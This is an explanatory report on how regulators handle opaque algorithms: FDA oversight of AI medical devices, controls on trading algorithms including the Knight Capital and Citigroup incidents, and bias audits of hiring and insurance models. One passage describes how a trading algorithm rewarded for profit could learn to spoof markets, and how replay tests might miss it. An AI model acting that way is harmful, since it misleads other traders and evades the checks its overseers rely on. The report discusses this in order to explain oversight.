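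Generative AI makes this problem much worse, because users can ask it almost anything. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, acknowledged that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" might not suit generative AI, as Digital Health Insights reports. It suggested assessing competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, and combining benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use.

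Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for more monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers might have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it is built on. These ideas are still only in a discussion paper, on which the agency took comments until 19 October.

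Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists. In 2026 both received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

### Approving changes in advance

A trial is evidence about the version of the software that the researchers tested. A maker that retrains its model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA can authorize along with the device. A plan lists the intended changes, describes how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

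For example, the maker of an eye-screening device could plan to retrain it for a second camera. The plan might allow release only if the new version reached 85 per cent sensitivity on 400 new cases. If it reached only 82 per cent, the maker would have to keep the old version or go back to the FDA.

The FDA authorized a plan of this kind for UpDoc that covers six categories of change, including adding languages and new sources of glucose readings. Updated software must pass every automated test, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. No change may alter "core clinical decision-making", but the plan lets the company add dosing features for meals, and it may be hard to tell whether a new dosing feature changes core clinical decision-making.

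When a company can foresee a change, a change control plan avoids delays like the one Upstart faced over its credit model, because the regulator approves the test in advance instead of examining each new version.

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices more generally. It recommended that makers describe how they developed a model, what data they used and how well the model performed for different groups. A draft is not in force, and even final FDA guidance generally only makes recommendations.

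### Software that escapes device review

Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation if they can check the basis of its advice. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains its current interpretation. The software must meet four conditions. It may not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a lab result. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

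For the last condition, the FDA (2026) recommends telling users in plain language what data the software needs, what general method it uses, and how its maker developed and tested it. The FDA also recommends telling them about relevant facts or missing data for the individual patient. It accepts machine learning as a general method and does not ask for an account of the model's internal computations, so a maker might satisfy this condition with a good post-hoc explanation.

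One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA would therefore regulate the software as a device, though the maker could still sell it after any required review.

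Transparency alone does not exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if it uses a simple published formula, because a clinician in an emergency has too little time to check the warning.

The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington does not regard the revision as a fundamental deregulatory shift.

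Makers generally decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, so a company can avoid having the FDA check its model's accuracy by attaching a plausible explanation. The exemption relies on doctors to notice bad advice, but the biased X-ray models described earlier misled clinicians even when heat maps showed the fault.

### The comparison with drugs

People who defend opaque medical AI often cite drugs as a precedent. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and how it works is still uncertain. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. American law requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but does not require that its mechanism be known. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer must state that on the label.

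A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a large randomized trial, two of these drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients on them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London draws on this history to argue that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. He would restrict each system to tasks for which someone has tested its accuracy and reliability, much as the FDA restricted IDx-DR.

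Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but it can't show the doctor whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume the model responded to whatever they would have looked for. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead of relying on such explanations, though they think explanation tools can help developers find faults.

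Two differences weaken the comparison with drugs. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but an X-ray model's input changes with the scanner and the staff who use it. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, whereas the IDx-DR trial measured whether the software agreed with experts, not whether fewer people went blind.

### Pneumonia models that learned the wrong thing

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a model made of readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that followed the model might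 have sent these patients home.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable additive model, with some interactions between pairs of factors, on data from 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern too, but doctors could remove it. The model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived about 86 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a random forest did.

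X-ray models have learned misleading patterns of another kind. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes neural networks trained to detect pneumonia. About 34 per cent of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, but only about 1 per cent of those from another did. A network trained on images from both could therefore do well just by recognizing the source. Ranking images by hospital system alone put an image with pneumonia above one without pneumonia 86 per cent of the time.

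The network scored 93 per cent on new images from the same two hospital systems but 82 per cent on images from a third. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside patients to label left and right.

### Missing validation and recalls

Tests at other hospitals can expose such problems, but many authorized devices have little published clinical evidence. In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorizations and found no published clinical validation for 226, or 43 per cent. Only 22 devices had gone through a randomized trial. The FDA may have seen unpublished tests, but hospitals choosing a device can't check them.

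Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that, of 950 devices authorized up to November 2024, 60 had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because a recall can also result from an ordinary software bug.

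### Which failures inspection would catch

Hospitals have also used models that the FDA had not authorized. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested one of these, a sepsis prediction model made by the health records company Epic, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. The model was a logistic regression, which people can interpret, but Epic kept its details secret.

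The three cases call for different checks:

| Failure | Would tests at other hospitals catch it? | Would inspection catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma counted as protective | Probably not, if those hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively | Yes, if a doctor reads the pattern |
| X-ray model recognizes the hospital system | Yes, its accuracy falls | Yes, in part, because heat maps point to the markers |
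| Sepsis model misses most cases | Yes | Probably not, because sensible-looking weights can still predict badly |

Inspection also fails when people cannot recognize what a model has detected. Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, but the researchers could not work out how the networks did it. A regulator can still measure whether such a model makes more mistakes for one group than another.

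The asthma case is the most serious problem for London's argument because the model's predictions were accurate. Patients with asthma did die less often under the care they were getting, but using the prediction to change that care would have been dangerous. A randomized trial of the model in use could have revealed the danger, but only after some patients who should have been in intensive care had been sent home. A doctor who read the rule could see the problem before anyone was harmed.

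## Controls on trading algorithms

A European trading firm can launch a new algorithm without asking a regulator, whereas a device maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell its software. The trading firm must test the algorithm, cap the orders it can send and be able to stop it immediately. These precautions can limit the damage from a faulty algorithm even when nobody at the firm knows why it placed an order.

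Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient, apply trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. They must also stop their systems from disrupting the market or being used for market abuse. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, adds detailed rules, which have applied since January 2018. The UK kept its own version of these rules when it left the EU.

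The rules apply when a computer sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. A firm can't avoid them by having a trader approve each order, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding text from the EU's securities markets regulator.

### From development to live trading

Suppose a firm builds an algorithm to trade shares. Several hundred boosted trees predict whether a share's price will rise over the next ten seconds, and the algorithm buys or sells accordingly. (The figures in this example are invented.)

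RTS 6 requires the firm to test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems, so that a bug can't send a real order. The firm must also ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave "in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. To test this, the firm might replay the orders and prices from a day when the market fell 8 per cent. A replay can reveal bad behaviour under that day's conditions, but no set of replays covers every situation the algorithm might meet.

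Conformance tests, which are narrower, check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's system. An algorithm that misreads a completed purchase as a failed one, for example, may buy the same shares twice.

A person chosen by senior management must then authorize the launch. Before the launch, the firm must set limits on the number of different shares the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. For example, the firm could start with five shares on one exchange, orders of up to €50,000 and a total position of €1 million, then raise the limits if no problems arise. RTS 6 calls this controlled deployment but does not specify how low the first limits must be.

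Once the algorithm is live, automatic checks apply to every order. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range, and other controls cap each order's value and number of shares, as well as the number of messages sent to the exchange. A throttle disables the algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

The firm needs several limits because each one misses some faults. For example, a faulty algorithm might buy €50,000 of shares and immediately sell them for 0.1 per cent less, ten times a second. It would stay far below its position limit of €1 million but lose €500 a second, or €300,000 in ten minutes. A throttle that disables it after 200 purchases would limit the loss to €10,000.

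Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the trading in real time. The firm must also have a kill function to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

Each year the firm assesses its algorithms and controls. The risk function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

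### Who has to understand the algorithm

RTS 6 spreads the duty to understand across the firm:

| Who | What they need |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff | "At least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading systems and algorithms operate |
| Staff who manage the algorithms | Sufficient technical knowledge of the systems, how to test and monitor them, the trading strategies and the firm's legal obligations |
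| Staff responsible for risk and compliance | Sufficient knowledge of algorithmic trading, the skill to follow up alerts and the authority to challenge traders |
| A firm that buys its software | Sufficient knowledge and documents to comply with the rules itself |

A compliance officer could probably meet the first requirement by knowing that the algorithm predicts short-term price movements from recent orders, trades when the predicted gain exceeds the cost of trading, and stops at certain limits. The officer doesn't have to know how the trees combine the data.

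Compliance staff must stay in continuous contact with people who have "detailed technical knowledge" of the algorithms. But even those people may be unable to explain why a model built from decision trees predicted a price rise at a particular moment. The authority to challenge traders resembles effective challenge in bank supervision, although here the grounds are disorderly trading or suspected market abuse rather than a weakness in the model's design.

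### Knight Capital

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The rule was already in place on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software because of a mistake in installing new code. Knight lost more than $460 million.

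The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the mistake back nine years. Knight had a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003, Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function.

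In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, Power Peg kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short.

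Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They would have done better to disconnect the router before diagnosing the fault, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it.

A simple limit could have stopped most of this. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It could have applied both checks without anyone remembering what Power Peg was.

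Choosing where to put a limit still takes some understanding. When Knight assessed its compliance with the new rule, its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data for live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without looking for similar ones.

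Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their own limits.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This created $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks.

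The trader checked one value on the screen, but a price feed was down and the software had used a default price of −1. Multiplying 58 million units by −1 gave −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale. A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override.

Other controls worked better:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
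|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by limits that traders couldn't override | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the electronic trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trader cancelled the basket after about 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. These sales were 0.3 per cent of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

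The trading algorithm performed as expected. It was designed to spread orders over the day, which is one reason so little of the basket was sold. A perfect understanding of the algorithm wouldn't have prevented the accident, because the mistake was in the instructions it was given.

The most important missing control was a firm limit on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. London had a limit for each stock, but at $2 billion it was far too high, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million within days. During the market turmoil of March 2020, staff had also loosened the control that suspended trading in a stock, raising its trigger from a 5 per cent price move to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed the setting for two years.

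Human monitoring failed almost completely. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), one team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. The trader found the error after noticing that the desk's position was far from what it should have been. The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately but never how an order moved through all of them.

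The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup about its poor trading controls since 2018 but had not got them fixed in time.

### What supervisors found at other firms

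The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed trading algorithms in 2018 and 2025. The first review found that firms were reducing their risks but needed to better document development and testing, according to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. For the second, the FCA examined the RTS 6 self-assessments and supporting documents of ten firms that trade with their own money.

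The self-assessments had improved, but Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) notes that some did not cover all of RTS 6. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) lists outdated or incomplete policies, poor documentation and inconsistent compliance oversight. The FCA also found material weaknesses in testing and market-abuse surveillance, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

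Ten firms are too few to show how common these faults are, but both reviews, seven years apart, found problems with documentation and testing. These problems matter more under this approach than they would if someone outside the firm approved each algorithm, because the firm's own tests are the main evidence that an algorithm is safe to launch.

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators held a joint review, prompted by the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, where Citigroup had sold some of its unwanted basket. They found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were "not always robust". ESMA responded in 2026 with more specific advice. Traders should not be able to override a hard limit themselves, and firms should apply limits to a whole order as well as to the small orders an algorithm splits it into. Without a limit on the whole order,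 an algorithm stuck in a loop could send thousands of small orders that are each within the limit, much as Knight's router did.

### Algorithms that learn

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. Their rules cover any trading algorithm, so firms must also apply them to models that they retrain or that adjust themselves while trading.

RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial change, and ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a model. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if each weekly update makes the algorithm's average order 2 per cent larger, no single update looks important, but after a year the average order is 2.8 times its original size. A cap on order size would eventually stop this growth, but it would not catch a gradual change in which shares the algorithm buys or when it buys them.

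The record-keeping rules fit these models poorly. A firm must record who made each material change to its software, who approved it and what it consisted of. If a model updates itself overnight, the firm can record that the update happened and who allowed it, but may not be able to describe the change usefully.

ESMA also reasons that because compliance staff need a general understanding of the algorithms, the algorithms "should be explainable", and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This goes further than the text of RTS 6, since the compliance officer in the earlier example has the required general understanding but cannot explain any individual prediction. ESMA does not define an adequate explanation, and neither does the EU AI Act for trading algorithms, because it does not currently classify them as high-risk.

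ESMA also relies on limits for the most advanced models. Some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders. ESMA wants firms to account for the risks of such signals when they design their pre-trade controls. The signals can therefore remain opaque as long as the algorithm that acts on them has sensible limits.

### When limits can replace understanding

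Limits work well in trading for reasons that have little to do with the algorithms. A firm can measure most of the harm in money, and it learns of the harm within seconds or minutes. All the harm also comes through orders sent to an exchange, which the firm can count and block. By contrast, when bank supervisors accept compensating controls for a model that a bank can't validate, the bank may wait years to learn whether the controls were tight enough.

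The people who set the limits must understand the business rather than the model. Someone at Citigroup had to know the size of a normal basket and choose a limit somewhat above it, but nobody needed to know how the algorithm timed its orders to see that a $444 billion basket was absurd. RTS 6 leaves the choice of limit largely to the firm. Traders will tend to push limits upwards, because a limit set too low blocks profitable trades every day, while one set too high causes no losses until there is an accident.

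A limit on one firm also can't control what many firms do together. Suppose ten firms each hold €10 million of the same share. The first firm's algorithm sells its whole holding once the price has fallen 2 per cent, the second firm's at 3 per cent, and so on up to 11 per cent for the tenth. Each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. If bad news causes a 2 per cent fall, the first firm's sale triggers the second's, and so on until the price is 12 per cent lower, even though every firm has placed just one ordinary order within its limits.

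None of the firms would have found this in testing, because a firm can't put its competitors' algorithms into its test environment. The annual stress test wouldn't find it either, because it checks whether a firm's systems can handle heavy traffic. Exchanges can halt trading without understanding the algorithms, but only after prices have moved too quickly.

Manipulation is harder to stop with limits. Suppose the algorithm in the earlier example wants to sell 1,000 shares at €20. It places eight orders to buy 2,500 shares each at €19.98. Other traders see the demand and raise their bids to €20.05. The algorithm sells its shares for an extra €50 and cancels the eight orders, a tactic traders call spoofing. Each order was worth just under €50,000, and the algorithm never came near its position limit, yet it misled the market.

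An algorithm can learn to spoof without being programmed to if it is rewarded for profit and can learn how other traders react. A model trained only on recorded prices is less likely to discover spoofing, because recorded prices don't respond to its orders. For the same reason, a test that replays past trading may not reveal that a model has learned to spoof.

RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation in addition to limits. Software can flag large orders that a firm cancels just after trading in the opposite direction. But honest firms also cancel many orders when prices change, so an investigator has to work out why the algorithm cancelled the flagged ones. If people can read the algorithm's rules, the investigator can look for the reason in them. If the algorithm uses boosted trees, the firm can rerun the model on the same market data with the opposite trade removed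 and see whether it still cancels. This test can provide good evidence about a suspicious pattern, but only after someone has noticed it. Surveillance software built around known tricks may not flag a new one.

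## Bias audits of hiring and insurance algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer screen applicants with an opaque model if an independent auditor has calculated within the past year how often it selects people of each sex and race, and the employer publishes the results. The law does not require anyone to know how the model works, nor does it limit what the model can do, as trading firms do with their algorithms. The city adopted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

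### Which tools the law covers and who audits them

*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, sets out the details. The law covers software that makes predictions about candidates or sorts them into classes, if a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights. A scorecard that a manager wrote by hand is exempt, even if it is biased.

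For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule conclusions from other evidence. The law applies, for example, if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, an interview 35 and references 25. If the employer changes the interview to 45 per cent and references to 15, the law no longer applies, although the score still counts for 40 per cent. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

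The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can do all the required calculations from a spreadsheet of applicants and results.

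### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of adverse impact. The software would have had to select 80 women to reach 0.80.

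The size of the groups matters too. The difference between the two selection rates here is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the software had selected five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. If the tool scores people without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

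The employer must post the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool and tell them which qualifications the tool assesses. It does not have to tell applicants why they were rejected, whereas a US lender must give reasons for denying credit.

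Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits, and DCWP explains that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a poor result. One example in DCWP's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, though the second figure is based on only 12 women. Local Law 144 would let the employer publish these results and keep using the tool, but the employer might be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

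### How the data can change the result

An employer can rely on an audit that pools results from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose the employer in the first example pools its data with companies where the software selected 400 of 800 men and 400 of 800 women. The combined rates are 50 per cent for men and 46 per cent for women, for a ratio of 0.92. Women who apply to the first employer still face a ratio of 0.60, but they can't see this from the published audit.

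Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither company. Suppose one company has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects 60 per cent of each group, while another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects 10 per cent of each. The pooled ratio for women is 0.27. DCWP does not require the companies to be hiring for similar jobs.

Missing data can be just as misleading. If 80 of the 140 women rejected in the first example had left the question about sex blank, the auditor would count 60 selected out of 120 women, and the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 1.00. The audit must report the 80 unknowns, but readers can't tell who they were. DCWP forbids auditors from inferring people's missing sex or race data. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, for which the city sets no standards.

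These problems may get worse. The city takes its categories from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers count their workers by sex and race. In July, the EEOC (2026), the agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination, proposed abolishing the form, which would force the city to find another source for its categories. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the difficulties they had in developing audit software for a commercial firm.

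### How many employers complied

Few audits have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 in the first six months. In *Null Compliance*, a larger check by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), 155 student investigators looked at the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that it didn't influence their decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.80. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because an employer with a bad result has good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply.

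In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 possible violations, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. According to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city agency had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. Applicants can complain, but many don't know that software screened them.

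The penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to Gibson Dunn (2023), but an employer that publishes a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. While enforcement is weak, not publishing may well be cheaper. The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

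### Insurance in Colorado and New York

Colorado took a stricter approach to insurers in 2021 with SB 21-169, which covers life, car, home and health insurance. Insurers may not use outside consumer data, or a model that relies on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability, religion or several other characteristics, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). A bad enough result can therefore make it illegal to use the model, whereas a bad result alone never does so under Local Law 144.

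A bias audit requires someone to define what counts as a bad result. In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator adopted rules on how life insurers should govern their models. It then proposed tests for whether their underwriting discriminated by race or ethnicity (Troutman Pepper, 2023). The proposal would have required insurers to estimate each applicant's race from their name and location, using a statistical method called BIFSG.

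The method combines several weak clues. Suppose 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 30 to 70. If Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 90 to 70, or a probability of about 56 per cent. The applicant's first name can shift the estimate again.

Estimates of group membership can fill in missing data, but they tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, a ratio of 0.75. If the groups are the same size and the method puts one person in five in the wrong group, the measured approval rates are 76 and 64 per cent. The measured ratio is then 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths benchmark used in employment.

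The proposed tests have not become binding. When life insurers asked how to describe their testing in the annual reports due in December 2024, the Colorado Division of Insurance waived the requirement because it had not yet adopted any tests, as its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* states. The Division reissued the waiver in June 2026 for life, car and health insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Five years after the ban, insurers must follow the governance rules, but Colorado has no official way to measure whether their models discriminate.

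New York's financial regulator combined outcome tests with explanations in a July 2024 circular letter on underwriting and pricing. Alston & Bird (2024) describe the assessment in the letter as mandatory, while Tam and Potesky (2024), in *AI in Insurance Update*, describe the letter as a statement of the regulator's expectations. The underlying ban on unfair discrimination is binding in either case.

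The assessment has three steps. The insurer first checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the difference. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory way of meeting the same business need. For example, an insurer that charges one ethnic group more might find that a variable on shopping habits causes most of the gap but adds little accuracy, and so drop it.

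Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) notes that the department also expects insurers to demonstrate actuarial validity, meaning that their data and models have a sound relationship to risk. Under the department's letter, insurers should also give customers specific reasons for adverse decisions, and can't use a vendor's trade secrets as an excuse for vagueness. A New York insurer therefore needs to understand much more about its model than a New York employer does.

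### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado passed a much wider law in May 2024, SB 24-205, on "high-risk" AI in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. It would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

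Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It also entitles people to an explanation of adverse outcomes. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 law was "pretty aggressive".

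Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must adopt rules on the law's disclosure requirements by the same date. A rejected job applicant in Colorado will then be able to learn something about their own case but nothing about how the tool treats men and women overall. Applicants in New York City can learn only about the tool's overall treatment of men and women.

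### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.60 faces less legal risk from the federal government than it did in 2024. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the employer intended no harm. The Supreme Court recognized these disparate-impact claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. The employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but loses if the applicant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

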